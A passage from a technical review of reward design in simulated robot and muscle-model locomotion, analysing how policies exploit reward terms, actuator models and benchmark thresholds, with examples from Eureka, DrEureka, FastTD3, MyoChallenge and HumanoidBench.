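The air-time term encourages longer steps, but it measures only how long each foot stays off the ground, so a robot could hop with all its feet in the air or hold one leg up permanently.

Under Rudin and colleagues' reward, hopping lowers the robot's score. The air-time term subtracts 0.5 from the seconds spent in the air, so a hop shorter than half a second loses points. A longer hop incurs a large penalty for vertical velocity. To stay in the air for half a second, a body has to leave the ground at about 2.45 metres per second, and the square of its vertical speed averages 2 over the flight. The reward multiplies this by 4, so the penalty is 8 points a step, while perfect tracking earns 1.5.

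A robot could gain a little reward by keeping one leg raised. The Go1 version of the term gives the reward when a foot lands. If the legged_gym term works the same way, a foot that swings for 0.3 seconds earns $2 \times (0.3 - 0.5) = -0.4$ points at each landing, while a foot that never lands earns zero. For a robot that takes a stride every 0.6 seconds, keeping one leg raised would avoid a loss of 0.4 points per stride, which is less than 1% of the 45 points it would earn for perfect tracking. A robot on three legs would probably lose more than this by rocking.

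These are calculations from the formula, so they are weak evidence. Rudin and colleagues mention neither behaviour in their four-legged robots. When they trained Cassie, a two-legged robot, they had to add a reward for standing on one foot before it would walk, but they do not describe what it did without that reward. The reward rules out a gait in which both feet always land together, but a robot that hops on one leg, like the one-legged hopper of the 2018 contest, would still earn it.

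Later rewards have more terms of this kind. The documentation of UniLab, a robot-training library, lists settings for a Go1 reward with a 0.5-second air-time threshold and separate terms for foot height and gait. The reward also has a fivefold scale on a joint-position penalty that, judging by its name, applies when the robot stands still. A gait term could stop a robot from holding up one leg. The documentation gives no reasons for these terms, so they show only what a developer thought worth controlling.

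### Rewards written by a language model

Designers usually find the weights by trial and error. *Eureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023) cites a survey in which 92% of reinforcement learning researchers and practitioners said they worked this way, and 89% said their resulting rewards were not optimal. The Eureka system automates the process. OpenAI's language model GPT-4 writes 16 reward functions based on a description of the task and the simulator code that defines the robot's measurements and actions. The system trains a policy with each one in Isaac Gym and scores the policies with a separate measure of success, the fitness function. GPT-4 then receives the best reward function, with a summary of how the value of each term changed during training, and writes 16 new versions.

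Each search has five such rounds, and the team ran five searches for each task, testing 400 reward functions per task. The resulting rewards beat those of human experts on 83% of the 29 tasks, by an average of 52% on a normalised scale. The tasks covered 10 kinds of robot, and 20 of them were for a pair of simulated hands.

The fitness function can miss things that people care about. For a simulated humanoid learning to run, the team replaced the automatic summary with a person's written comments on how the motion looked. They then showed 20 people unfamiliar with the project videos of this runner and the runner with the best fitness score, in random order. A large majority preferred the runner trained on comments, which was somewhat slower but had a safer and more stable gait, as the comments had asked. Their preference doesn't make the faster runner an exploit, since speed was the aim and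 nobody tested either gait on a robot.

DrEureka, the successor, did include such a test. The task was to make a Go1 run forward at 2 metres per second. One version of the prompt asked only for that. The other added that the policy would run on a real robot and should be steady, with the torso level and near a height of 0.34 metres, and with smooth leg movements that stayed within the joints' limits. From the short prompt GPT-4 produced

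$$r = \exp\left(-\frac{(v-2)^2}{2}\right) - 0.25\,\lVert a_t - a_{t-1} \rVert - 0.25\,\lVert \omega \rVert$$

where $a_t$ is the action at step $t$ and $\omega$ the rate at which the body rotates. From the longer prompt it produced a product of five factors, for speed, height, level orientation, joint limits and smoothness. The team trained policies on both, without domain randomization, and ran them on a 5-metre track in the laboratory.

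| Prompt | Speed in simulation (m/s) | Speed on the real robot (m/s) |
|---|---|---|
| Task only | 1.83 ± 0.05 | 0.0 ± 0.0 |
| Task and safety instruction | 1.70 ± 0.11 | 1.21 ± 0.39 |

In simulation, the faster robot dragged three feet and its hip along the ground. On the track, it fell on its face at the starting line. The shorter formula doesn't account for the height of the body or which parts touch the ground. The longer formula adds a height factor. If the dragging robot carried its torso 10 centimetres too low, that factor would be $\exp(-5 \times 0.1) = 0.61$, and multiplying it by the speed factor of 0.84 would give 0.51. An upright robot moving at 1.70 metres per second would score higher, with 0.74 from the same two factors.

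The dragging gait is among the best-documented exploits in legged training. It scored higher than an acceptable gait, relied on the absence of certain reward terms, and failed completely outside the simulator. Because the two rewards compared differ in several ways, it is unclear whether the missing terms or the simulator's contact physics did more to make dragging fast.

The search for rewards has the same weakness as the search for policies. For this task, fitness was $\exp(-(v-2)^2/0.25)$, summed over the episode. At steady speeds the dragging robot would get about 0.89 a step and the upright one 0.70, so an automatic search would keep the reward that produced the dragging. Ma and colleagues expected this. They argue that a robot can often score higher in simulation by overexerting its motors or moving unnaturally, and that the search then favours rewards without safety terms. They put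 the safety requirements in the prompt because penalties added afterwards can overwhelm the rest of the reward and make the robot overcautious.

Even with a good reward, the results depended on the ranges of friction, mass and other physical properties that the simulator randomized during training. Ma and colleagues kept the reward from the longer prompt and changed only these ranges. When GPT-4 chose them within limits that the team had derived from simulation tests, the policies averaged 1.66 metres per second on the real robot, compared with 1.32 for the human-designed setup. When GPT-4 chose them without those limits, 15 of 16 policies moved jerkily and dangerously, and many immediately tripped the robot's motor protection.

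### One reward, two learning algorithms

Ma and colleagues write the outcome of training as

$$\pi = \mathcal{A}(M, \mathcal{T}, R)$$

where $M$ is the simulator, $\mathcal{T}$ the range of physical conditions, $R$ the reward and $\mathcal{A}$ the learning algorithm. The two prompts changed $R$, and the experiment with random ranges changed $\mathcal{T}$. A different team changed $\mathcal{A}$.

*FastTD3* (Seo, Sferrazza and colleagues, 2025) describes a fast version of TD3, a descendant of the DDPG algorithm that many contestants used in 2017. Like DDPG, it is off-policy, meaning that it reuses old experience, while PPO, the usual choice for legged robots, learns only from fresh experience. The team trained a Unitree G1 humanoid in MuJoCo Playground with FastTD3 and PPO, first using a reward that they believed earlier developers had tuned for PPO, then one that they tuned for FastTD3 by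 strengthening the penalties.

| Reward | PPO | FastTD3 |
|---|---|---|
| Tuned for PPO | Natural walk | Abrupt arm movements, unfit for a real robot |
| Tuned for FastTD3, with stronger penalties | Slow to train, walks too slowly to be useful | Smooth, stable walk |

Each reward worked with the algorithm its designers had used and failed with the other. Seo and colleagues conclude that episode return may not capture how useful a policy is in practice. They used the PPO-tuned reward for all their other simulation experiments. The MuJoCo Playground learning curves, which show FastTD3 training faster than PPO, therefore come from a reward that led at least one of the benchmark's robots to move its arms too abruptly for deployment.

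A reward assigns a score to every possible policy, but an algorithm tries only some of them. Even when PPO learns a natural walk, there may be policies with equal or higher scores that it never reaches, for example because it changes the policy only a little at a time. TD3 adjusts each action in whatever direction its critic predicts will increase reward, so it can find behaviour that the reward weights discourage too weakly. A developer who calls a reward safe has usually shown only that one algorithm, with one set of settings, found no exploit in it. The *Eureka* paper similarly warns that the same reward can perform very differently under one algorithm when the algorithm's settings change.

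The experiment does not prove that the arm movements were an exploit. That would require the flailing policy to score at least as well as the natural walk under the same reward, and Seo and colleagues do not compare the two returns. FastTD3 might have stopped at a lower-scoring policy. The researchers also show and describe the gaits but report no measurements of arm motion or walking speed.

The other failure looks like a local optimum, because under the stronger penalties PPO learned a slow gait while FastTD3 learned a smooth walk. With the tracking kernel of legged_gym, a robot that walks at 0.8 metres per second when the command is 1 keeps 85% of the linear velocity reward. Whether or not the G1's reward had the same kernel width, stronger penalties make it more attractive to give up a little speed for less effort.

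When Seo and colleagues moved to a real robot, the Booster T1, they fixed its arms, waist and heading and controlled only 12 joints. A robot with fixed arms cannot flail them, so the successful transfer is little evidence about the arm flailing they saw in the G1. *Learning Sim-to-Real Humanoid Locomotion in 15 Minutes* (2025) points out this limitation and trains policies for all the joints of the G1 and T1. It sets the range of each action from the robot's joint limits, which restricts what the policy can do. It also pushes the robots as often as every one to three seconds during training, which makes reckless motion riskier. Neither measure depends on finding the right penalty weight.

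A more capable algorithm can also improve a gait. In *Learning Realistic Athletic Sprinting Without Demonstrations* (2026), simulated runners trained on the same objective with three algorithms. Those trained with FastTD3 and SAC, both off-policy algorithms, covered about 100 metres in 10 seconds with long, dynamic strides. Those trained with PPO covered about 60 metres in the same time with shorter strides, although each PPO training iteration used 24 times as much simulated experience. The more athletic gaits also scored higher, so better optimization brought the runners closer to what the designers wanted. The result probably differs from the G1's because few gaits work at top speed, as in the muscle contests.

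### An energy penalty that produced natural gaits

A long list of penalties is not always necessary. Fu and colleagues trained a four-legged Unitree A1 to move at a set speed $v^*$ with the reward

$$r = 20\,v^* - 20\,|v_x - v^*| - v_y^2 - \omega_{yaw}^2 - 0.04\,\boldsymbol{\tau}^T \dot{\mathbf{q}}$$

where $v_x$ and $v_y$ are the forward and sideways velocities and $\omega_{yaw}$ is the turning rate. The last term multiplies each motor's torque by its joint's speed, which gives the mechanical power, and adds up the 12 motors. The first term is a survival bonus. Because it grows with the target speed, a motionless robot earns exactly zero at every target: it gets $20 v^*$ for staying up and loses $20 v^*$ for not moving. Each additional bit of speed up to the target adds the same amount of reward. During training, the robot first learned to stand still using very little energy, and then began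 to move.

The team trained three separate policies with the same settings, one for each target speed. No reward term specified a gait, but the slowest robot walked, the middle one trotted with diagonal legs in step, and the fastest one bounced, with all four feet off the ground for about half of each cycle. The real A1 showed the same footfall patterns. For comparison, the team also simulated a conventional controller that plans forces for a fixed pattern of steps. They also calculated the Froude number, $v^2/gh$, where $v$ is speed, $g$ is gravitational acceleration, and $h$ is hip height. Animals of different sizes but similar build tend to use the same gait at the same Froude number.

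| Gait | Target speed (m/s) | Speed on the real robot (m/s) | Energy per metre, learned | Energy per metre, conventional | Froude number, robot | Froude number, sheep |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walk | 0.375 | 0.396 | 30.7 | 87.0 | 0.059 | 0.05 |
| Trot | 0.9 | 0.914 | 41.2 | 77.2 | 0.316 | 0.30 |
| Bounce | 1.5 | 1.714 | 90.7 | 93.9 | 1.110 | 1.10 |

Policies trained without the energy term tapped the ground at high frequency, which wastes energy, can burn out the motors and does not transfer to a real robot. Adding the term also reduced quantities that other teams penalise separately, such as torque, foot slip and joint speed, during training.

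The energy penalty worked where the effort penalty of the 2018 contest failed partly because it is larger. If the energy figures are in joules, it removes about 6% of the maximum reward for the walk, 9% for the trot and 17% for the bounce. The backward walker of 2018 lost 0.07% of its score to effort. Real animals and robots also have to spend energy to move, so the penalty supplies one of the missing constraints on Mishra and colleagues' list.

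Fu and colleagues did not rely on the reward alone. They ended an episode when the body dropped below 0.28 metres or tilted too far, which ruled out gaits like the hip-dragging run. They also limited how far each joint target could move from the standing pose. Finally, they had to train on slightly uneven ground, because on perfectly flat ground, with the same energy penalty, all ten training runs ended in unnatural and unstable gaits.

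A single policy for all speeds was also harder to train. When Fu and colleagues varied the target speed during training, the robot learned only to walk and trot, and it kept trotting at high speeds, where trotting wastes energy. To recover the bouncing gait, they had the new policy imitate the three specialised ones at first, then gradually phased out the imitation. PPO had failed to find the best gait even though the reward could rank the gaits correctly at each speed. Because they trained only with PPO, their results don't show whether FastTD3 would find a behaviour that PPO missed under the same reward.

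An incentive to save energy can also cause problems on other terrain, and it was part of the reason the robots described earlier stepped on the edges of gaps and stairs. Fu and colleagues tested their robot on rocks and loose planks, where it adapted with irregular steps, as animals do, but they did not test it on gaps with sharp edges.

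## Unrealistic use of motors and muscles

The simulator's actuator model turns a policy's actions into forces and determines how much torque a motor can produce. Penalties can discourage a policy from using torque, but they do not set this limit. If the actuator model is too permissive, a policy can move the body in ways that no real motor or muscle could.

### How an action becomes a torque

Policies for legged robots usually choose a target angle for each joint, and a proportional-derivative (PD) controller turns the target into a torque. Kang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Impact-Rich Rotational Maneuvers via Centroidal Velocity Rewards and Sim-to-Real Techniques*, give the formula as

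$$\tau = K_p\,(q^* - q) - K_d\,\dot q$$

where $q^*$ is the target angle, $q$ the current angle and $\dot q$ the speed of the joint. The first term pulls the joint toward the target like a spring, and the second resists motion like a damper. Suppose $K_p$ is 20 newton-metres per radian and the joint is at rest. A target 0.1 radians away produces 2 newton-metres. To get 20, the policy has to set a target a full radian away, even if it wants the joint to move only slightly.

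The motor then has to deliver that torque. A spinning motor generates a voltage that opposes its supply, so the greatest torque it can produce falls in a straight line as its speed rises. At low speeds a current limit caps the torque to prevent overheating. An imaginary motor might be able to produce at most

$$\tau_{max} = \min\left(100,\; 10\,(20 - \omega)\right)$$

newton-metres at a speed of $\omega$ radians per second. At 15 radians per second it can manage 50. Many training frameworks, according to Kang and colleagues, instead apply one fixed torque limit and one fixed speed limit. Under those rules the same motor could still push with 100 newton-metres at 15 radians per second. Its power, which is torque times speed, could reach 2,000 watts, when the real maximum is 1,000.

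### Targets of four full turns

An overly wide action range seems to encourage unrealistic motor commands. *Getting SAC to Work on a Massive Parallel Simulator* (Raffin, 2025) examines a task in NVIDIA's Isaac Sim in which the four-legged Unitree A1 follows velocity commands on flat ground. The task accepted actions from −100 to 100. The simulator multiplies each action by 0.25 and adds it to the joint's standing angle, so a policy could command a joint to move 25 radians, or about four full turns, from its standing position. Raffin found the same range in many other papers and code bases.

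After Raffin trained the robot with PPO, the policy rarely took extreme actions. Over 64,000 steps, fewer than one in a thousand actions fell outside the range from −5 to 5, where the limits set targets 72 degrees from the standing angle. The largest action was 7.2, which sets a target 103 degrees away. PPO stays in this region because it draws its first actions from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. Almost all of those actions set targets less than 43 degrees from the standing angle, and there is little reason for training to move them far beyond that.

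The off-policy algorithm SAC squeezes each action into the range from −1 to 1 and then stretches it to fill the range the task allows. A moderate action of 0.5 therefore became 50, a target two full turns away. The untrained robots thrashed about and learned nothing, so the oversized range was a fault in the training set-up rather than something a policy exploited. SAC solved the task after Raffin cut the range to 3% of its original size, enlarged the network and reduced the early exploration.

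The robot still tended to keep one leg in the air, and the SAC agents scored slightly below PPO. In the second part of the post, Raffin set each joint's limits to cover the middle 95% of a trained PPO policy's actions and ran an automatic search for better SAC settings. SAC then learned faster and scored higher, and the robot put its foot down, so the raised leg was probably a local optimum rather than an exploit of the reward for foot air time, which a raised leg can slightly increase.

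Raffin also quotes Nico Bohlinger, who had discussed the post with him, on a subtler use of out-of-range targets. A robot that has just been shoved needs to move its legs quickly, so its policy may set a target beyond a joint's physical limit. The bigger gap between the target and the joint's current angle produces more torque. Bohlinger describes this as tricking the PD controller, but he also sees a benefit because it lets the policy compensate for badly chosen values of $K_p$ and $K_d$. He offers no measurements, and confirming his remark from the recorded A1 actions would require the limits of each joint.

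Even if policies often set unreachable targets, this need not be an exploit. The controller on a real robot uses the same formula as the simulated one, so an unreachable target produces the same torque there, as long as the motor can supply it. The policy gains an unfair advantage only if the simulated motor supplies torque that the real one cannot. Kang and colleagues tested such a case.

### A front flip on one leg

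Their robot is a single leg that weighs 12.45 kilograms and stands 89 centimetres tall with its knee straight. It has a thigh, a calf, a powered knee and ankle, and a flat foot 20 centimetres long. They wanted it to do a front flip and trained it with PPO.

Designers often reward flips by the rotational speed of the robot's base, the part they treat as its body. On this robot the base is the thigh. Kang and colleagues compared that reward with two others, each applied during the half second in which the robot was supposed to be in the air. One rewarded the angular momentum $L$ of the whole robot about its centre of mass. The other rewarded the rotational speed of the whole robot,

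$$\omega = I^{-1} L$$

where $I$ is the moment of inertia, which shrinks when the leg folds up.

| Reward during the flight phase | What the robot did | Peak rotational speed (radians per second) |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of the thigh | Bent and straightened its knee without taking off | 8.7 (thigh only) |
| Angular momentum of the whole robot | Took off but did not turn all the way over | 4.8 (whole robot) |
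| Speed of the whole robot | Completed a front flip | 10.6 (whole robot) |

With the ordinary reward, the thigh and calf rotated in opposite directions, so their angular momenta cancelled and the robot as a whole did not turn. With the second reward, the robot kept its leg extended in flight, because folding it would have made the robot spin faster without adding angular momentum. With the third policy, the robot folded its knee after take-off and its rotation sped up by 43%, from 7.4 to 10.6 radians per second.

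The reward formula may partly explain the knee movement. The team's final reward counts forward rotation up to 10 radians per second but never subtracts more than 0.1 for backward rotation. If the thigh version had the same bounds, swinging the thigh forward brought a large reward and swinging it back brought almost no penalty. Without the lower bound, the total reward would be roughly proportional to the net angle turned, so a thigh that returned to its starting angle would receive no reward.

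The robot earned reward for spinning without flipping as the designers wanted, and a better measure of spin removed the behaviour. Whether this was an exploit depends on how much a real flip would have earned under the same reward, since a flip also rotates the thigh. If a flip would have scored much higher, the knee movement was a local optimum rather than an exploit, and the third reward helped the robot avoid it.

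### Torque that the motor could not supply

The evidence about motors is clearer. Kang and colleagues trained one policy with the realistic limit, which lowers the available torque at high speed, and another with fixed limits. The second policy completed the flip in its training simulator, but in a simulator with the realistic limit, the robot landed before it had turned all the way over. The policy commanded more torque than the motor could supply during take-off and when the knee folded in mid-air, the two moments the flip depends on.

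This comparison changes only the suspect feature, and the missing torque directly explains the failure, so mere brittleness is a less likely cause. The policy's success relied on an error in the actuator model. The policy trained with the realistic limit completed the flip in simulation and on the real robot, working close to its motors' limits, so the flip did not require the error. The team did not try the policy that relied on the error on the hardware, so its failure is known only from simulation.

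A realistic torque limit was enough for one flip but not for repeated ones. In an early version, the real robot completed its first flip but broke an ankle gear when it landed the second. The team had already penalised hard contacts with the ground, but this did not protect the gear because the ankle's linkage can redistribute the force of a landing between its parts. They added a penalty on the estimated load in the transmission, and ended a training episode with 50% probability whenever the load passed a critical threshold. They explain that an impact is so brief that the reward for a better flip may outweigh an occasional large penalty, but is less likely to outweigh the risk of losing all future reward.

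The retrained robot landed on a corner of its foot and rolled onto the rest, which spread the impact over time. The estimated peak torque on the gear fell from about 21 to 17 newton-metres, and the robot completed eight flips without breaking. Simulated gears never break, so the original landing exploited a missing constraint, like the dragged legs that Mishra and colleagues described, rather than a faulty motor.

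### Muscles switched fully on or off

Muscle models have their own limits on how quickly force can change. The policy chooses an excitation for each muscle, the simulated equivalent of the signal from a nerve, and the muscle's activation follows it with a delay. La Barbera, Pardo and colleagues (2021), in *OstrichRL*, give MuJoCo's version of the delay as

$$\frac{da}{dt} = \frac{u - a}{\tau(u,a)}$$

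where $u$ is the excitation and $a$ the activation, both between 0 and 1. The time constant $\tau$ is $0.01\,(0.5 + 1.5a)$ seconds when the activation is rising and $0.04/(0.5 + 1.5a)$ seconds when it is falling. Solving the equation shows that a resting muscle under full excitation reaches 90% activation after about 33 milliseconds. Once the excitation stops, a fully active muscle takes about 94 milliseconds to fall to 10%.

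The NNAISENSE team, which came second in the 2018 contest with its backward walker and its hopper, restricted its policy to muscle excitations of exactly 0 or 1, a scheme called bang-bang control. Most policies for such tasks choose each value from a continuous range. At each decision, NNAISENSE's policy gives every muscle a probability of being switched on, then switches it on or off at random according to that probability. With 19 muscles, there are $2^{19}$, or 524,288, possible combinations.

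In the volume by Kidziński and colleagues, the team reports that this had worked better in the previous year's contest. It presumes this is because the policy has fewer possibilities to search, explores them more efficiently, and is more likely to activate a muscle enough to produce movement. The delay makes the last reason plausible, because random excitations that change at every step largely average out and the limbs barely move in any consistent direction. Early in training, the team also held each action for four steps, or 40 milliseconds, which is long enough with MuJoCo's time constants to bring a resting muscle above 90% activation.

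A policy that keeps switching a muscle's excitation on and off produces an intermediate activation, so the muscles themselves did not jump between the two extremes. The contest's small effort penalty depended on the activations, so nothing in the score directly discouraged abrupt changes in excitation.

Bang-bang control, which sets each muscle's excitation to either 0 or 1, is unrealistic because a person's nervous system can grade muscle force much more finely. But there is little reason to call it an exploit. The contest allowed it, and the team that used it did so to speed up learning. No published comparison from 2018 shows that bang-bang control raised the final score or caused the odd gaits, and the winning team, whose model had earlier walked sideways, used continuous excitations.

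### Many activation patterns for one movement

The 2018 skeleton had 19 muscles and 14 degrees of freedom. Six of those degrees of freedom were the free movement of the pelvis through space, which no muscle drives directly, so the 19 muscles controlled only eight joint movements. A policy can therefore produce the same movement with many different patterns of muscle activation.

An elbow with two muscles is enough to show this. Suppose the biceps and the triceps each pull with a leverage of 4 centimetres, in opposite directions, and the elbow needs a torque of 10 newton-metres. Then

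$$0.04\,F_{biceps} - 0.04\,F_{triceps} = 10$$

The forearm moves the same way whether the biceps pulls with 250 newtons while the triceps rests or pulls with 500 newtons while the triceps pulls back with 250. If each muscle can produce at most 1,000 newtons and force is proportional to activation, effort measured as the sum of squared activations is 0.0625 in the first case and 0.3125 in the second, which is five times as much. A score based only on movement would be the same for both.

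La Barbera and colleagues saw unrealistic muscle use in a simulated ostrich with 120 muscles, 68 of them in the legs. They trained it to follow a recorded running motion and compared its muscle excitations with electrical recordings from emus, since nobody had made such recordings from ostriches. The patterns were broadly similar, but one calf muscle had an extra burst of excitation as the leg swung forward, which living birds do not usually show. The team expected more excitation than in real birds because the training reward did not penalise unnecessary muscle use.

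When the team simply rewarded the ostrich for forward speed, the gaits looked wrong too. At one stage the same gait kept emerging, with the toes bent unrealistically backward and the ankles straight. Adjustments to the model made the policies more varied and efficient, but the team still called the running unnatural and inefficient compared with the motion learned from recordings. A better gait would have received more reward for speed, so most of this was probably a failure of training, with unrealistic joint limits perhaps contributing.

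*Towards Embodied AI with MuscleMimic* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests how far realistic movement guarantees realistic muscle use. The researchers trained a policy to control a simulated person with 416 muscles and 72 degrees of freedom, using 972 recorded human motions, mostly walking, turning and running, as examples to imitate. They compared the simulated person's hip, knee and ankle angles with those of nine people walking at 1.2 metres per second. The mean correlation was 0.90, where 1 means the curves have exactly the same shape. For running it was 0.81.

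Simulated muscle activation was compared with human electromyography (EMG), which records a muscle's electrical activity, for eight muscles of the right leg. The correlations ranged from 0.2 to 0.6, depending on the muscle, the training run and the weight given to saving energy. Muscle patterns vary between people, and the best simulated muscles matched a person's about as well as another person's did. A standard method that calculates muscle activity from recorded motion did about as well as the policy. Still, as Li and colleagues point out, rewarding a policy for matching joint angles does not favor the particular muscle pattern that people use.

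A high correlation also does not show that the simulated person is using a normal amount of effort. If a simulated muscle is twice as active as a real one throughout the stride, its activity curve has the same shape and the correlation is 1.

For vertical jumps, Li and colleagues made every muscle five times as strong to compensate for MuJoCo's stiff tendons, which cannot store energy before take-off. They also found that jumps improved with an activation time constant of 50 milliseconds, although experiments suggest an upper limit of about 15 milliseconds. The designers disclosed these unrealistic changes, so the policy exploited nothing, but the resulting jumps are little evidence of how high a person could jump.

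### Effort as a tie-breaker

MyoChallenge 2025 dealt with effort by ranking, rather than by subtracting it from the score. In the table tennis event, a simulated arm and trunk with 273 muscles had to return a ball. There were no simulated legs, and two position controls moved the pelvis instead. The organisers, Wang and colleagues, first ranked teams by how often they succeeded. In the second phase they re-ranked teams whose success rates were within 10% of each other, putting the one with the lower effort ahead. They define effort as the mean of the squared activations,

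$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} a_i^2$$

where $n$ is the number of muscles. A result of 0 means that every muscle is at rest, and 1 that every muscle is fully active.

| Place | Team | Success | Effort | How the policy controlled the muscles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ActingAI | 64% | 0.1306 | Chose targets for 32 joint movements, which a separate controller turned into muscle signals |
| 2 | BioSyn | 60% | 0.1297 | Used linked groups of muscles for the hand, arm, trunk and pelvis |
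| 3 | LNSGroup | 61% | 0.8473 | Explored the full range of muscle signals |

The third team succeeded slightly more often than the second but used more than six times the effort. If the figures follow the formula, its effort was equivalent to having 85% of its muscles fully on and the rest off. The organisers scored each policy over 100 trials, so a difference of one percentage point could easily be due to chance, and effort was a reasonable way to separate the two. Applied strictly, the rule should also have put BioSyn ahead of ActingAI, because BioSyn's effort was marginally lower. The published efforts were recalculated, which may explain why the final order differs.

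The low efforts of ActingAI and BioSyn seem to come mainly from how their controllers were built, since neither team lists an effort penalty in its training reward. ActingAI's controller computed muscle signals from joint targets, and BioSyn controlled muscles in groups, which made opposing muscles less likely to pull against each other. Wang and colleagues attribute LNSGroup's high effort to its freedom to explore every combination of muscles. That freedom might help a policy discover better strokes, but many of the combinations waste effort.

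In the soccer event, the 290-muscle model had to walk up to a ball and score a penalty. The winning team, Servette MyoClub, started with a policy that already imitated human walking, then trained it to reach the ball and kick. The policy scored in 100% of trials in the first phase and 32% in the second, and no other team beat the baseline.

In the first phase, the player always started in the same place, facing a goalkeeper who never moved, and had 20 seconds to score. In the final evaluation, the starting position varied by up to 2.5 metres in each direction, the joint angles varied slightly, and the time limit was 10 seconds. The goalkeeper stood still in 10% of trials and otherwise moved along the goal line at random or followed the ball. A perfect score in the first phase therefore showed that the policy could kick past a motionless keeper from one spot. The fall to 32% reflects the harder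 task as well as any reliance on the fixed conditions, and the results do not show how much each contributed.

The winner's reported effort was 1.3174, above the formula's maximum. The soccer figures must be on a different scale or contain an error, so it isn't safe to compare them with the table tennis figures. The only other team listed in the first phase had a much lower effort than the winner but scored no goals, which shows why a contest cannot rank teams by effort alone.

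The teams followed the rules, and the organisers had openly announced that conditions would not vary in the first phase, so none of this suggests that anyone cheated. But a success rate does not measure how many muscles pulled against each other, and a score from fixed conditions does not show performance under other conditions.

### Where muscles help

Muscles can still make learned movement more natural when the reward is well designed. The delay in muscle activation filters out the fastest changes in force, and a designer can rule out much of the wasteful behaviour by penalising a single quantity, effort. Fu and colleagues' energy penalty had a similar effect on a robot with ordinary motors.

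Pierre Schumacher and colleagues took this approach to human walking in 2023. They trained muscle-driven models without any recordings of people, rewarding speed and penalizing effort and joint strain. They increased the weight of the effort penalty as the policy improved, so that the penalty did not discourage the first steps. The resulting gaits looked natural and withstood disturbances.

In 2024, Schumacher and colleagues programmed the electric motors of a four-legged robot to imitate muscles and trained its policies entirely in simulation. There, the policies were more robust and had more regular gaits than policies using ordinary motor control. They also ran on the real robot, which shows that control through imitated muscles can transfer to hardware, but the evidence that it is better than ordinary motor control comes mainly from the simulations.

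## Humanoid scores checked by viewers, other simulators and real robots

A return on HumanoidBench shows little about how the robot moved. Researchers who train humanoids have therefore also checked their policies by showing the motion to people, running the policy in a second physics engine, or testing it on a real robot, though none of these checks catches everything.

### What a passing score guarantees

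HumanoidBench's walking reward multiplies factors for head height, upright torso, control effort and forward speed, none of which can exceed 1. Under Sferrazza and colleagues' settings, the robot gets full marks for height if its head is at least 1.65 metres up, for posture if its torso leans less than about 26 degrees, and for speed if it moves forward at 1 metre per second or more. An episode lasts 1,000 steps, or 20 seconds, so the highest possible return is 1,000. The researchers set the threshold for success at 700 and call it a qualitative measure.

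Suppose a robot meets the conditions for height, posture and speed throughout. Its return is then 1,000 times the effort factor,

$$e = 0.2\left(4 + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} tol(u_i)\right)$$

where $n$ is the number of actuators and $tol(u_i)$ falls from 1 towards 0 as actuator $i$ works harder. If every actuator strains as hard as it can, the sum is 0, $e$ is 0.8 and the robot scores 800. If only the 19 actuators of the body strain while the 42 in the hands rest, $e$ is $0.2\,(4 + 42/61) = 0.94$ and the robot scores about 940. The hands therefore count for more than twice as much in the effort factor as the legs, trunk and arms together.

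Both scores are well above the 700 points needed to pass. A robot that hops on one leg, drags a foot or flails its arms still passes if it keeps its head up, its torso roughly vertical and its speed at 1 metre per second. The task is to walk without falling, but a robot that earns full marks for 14 seconds already has 700 points and passes even if it then falls.

Whether walking backward also passes depends on how the benchmark measures speed, which the paper describes in two ways. The task list gives forward velocity in a fixed direction of the simulated world, while the appendix defines it relative to the robot's own body. Scores on the crawling task suggest that the first description is right. A crawling robot's chest faces the floor, so it hardly moves forward relative to its own body. Without the speed term, it can earn at most 600 points, yet one algorithm averaged 957. If the walking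 task measures speed the same way, a robot that turns round and walks backward loses no points, like the Dancer in the 2018 contest.

The crawling task has its own loophole because the reward adds most of its terms instead of multiplying them. Correct body orientation is worth a quarter of the reward, so a robot that crawled through the tunnel belly-up, at the right height and speed, would still score at least 730, which counts as success.

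These loopholes are inferred from the formulas, and Sferrazza and colleagues do not report a policy that used them. They describe the motion of policies that failed, such as the ones that braced against the hurdle, but not the gaits of those that passed. The two best algorithms in their tests, DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2, both learn a model of the simulator and use it to choose actions. Their average returns over three training runs were:

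| Task | Success threshold | DreamerV3 | TD-MPC2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walk | 700 | 800 | 782 |
| Crawl | 700 | 879 | 957 |
| Run | 700 | 634 | 93 |
| Stairs | 700 | 131 | 70 |

The walking scores could come from a clean walk with a fall in some episodes, or from an ugly gait that never fell.

Faster methods have since made high scores easier to reach. Seo and colleagues report that FastTD3 solves a range of HumanoidBench tasks in under three hours on one GPU. If "solved" means passing the threshold, the robot may still walk in a way nobody would want. The benchmark is still in use. *When Does Non-Uniform Replay Matter in Reinforcement Learning?* (2026), a study of how algorithms should reuse old experience, includes 29 of its tasks with hands and 13 without.

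### Asking people which motion looks natural

*Hierarchical World Models as Visual Whole-Body Humanoid Controllers* (2024) compares return with human judgement. In five of its tasks, a simulated humanoid with 56 controllable joints sees through a camera and has to run down a corridor, jump hurdles or gaps, get round walls, or climb stairs. The reward in each is proportional to forward speed. An episode ends after 500 steps, or earlier if any part of the body other than the feet touches the floor. The researchers also added this rule to TD-MPC2, because without it the humanoid's behaviour became highly unrealistic.

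They compared two ways of controlling the body. In one, TD-MPC2 drives the joints directly. In the other, which they call Puppeteer, a low-level TD-MPC2 model learns to imitate 836 recorded clips of human movement. A high-level model then learns the task by setting target positions for the head, hands and feet, which the low-level model follows. Both methods receive the same task reward, so Puppeteer gets no extra reward for looking human.

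The researchers then showed 46 students ten pairs of ten-second clips, two pairs for each task, and asked which clip looked more natural and human-like. The clips in each pair appeared in random order, and the students could call them equal.

| Task | Return | TD-MPC2 more natural | Equal | Puppeteer more natural |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor | Similar | 0 | 2 | 90 |
| Hurdles | Similar | 0 | 0 | 92 |
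| Walls | Similar | 1 | 2 | 89 |
| Gaps | Similar | 0 | 0 | 92 |
| Stairs | TD-MPC2 higher | 1 | 5 | 86 |

Puppeteer won 449 of the 460 votes (97.6%), although its returns were no better, and on the stairs they were worse. The TD-MPC2 humanoid learned to "roll" up the steps, which was faster than walking. The researchers call this reward hacking.

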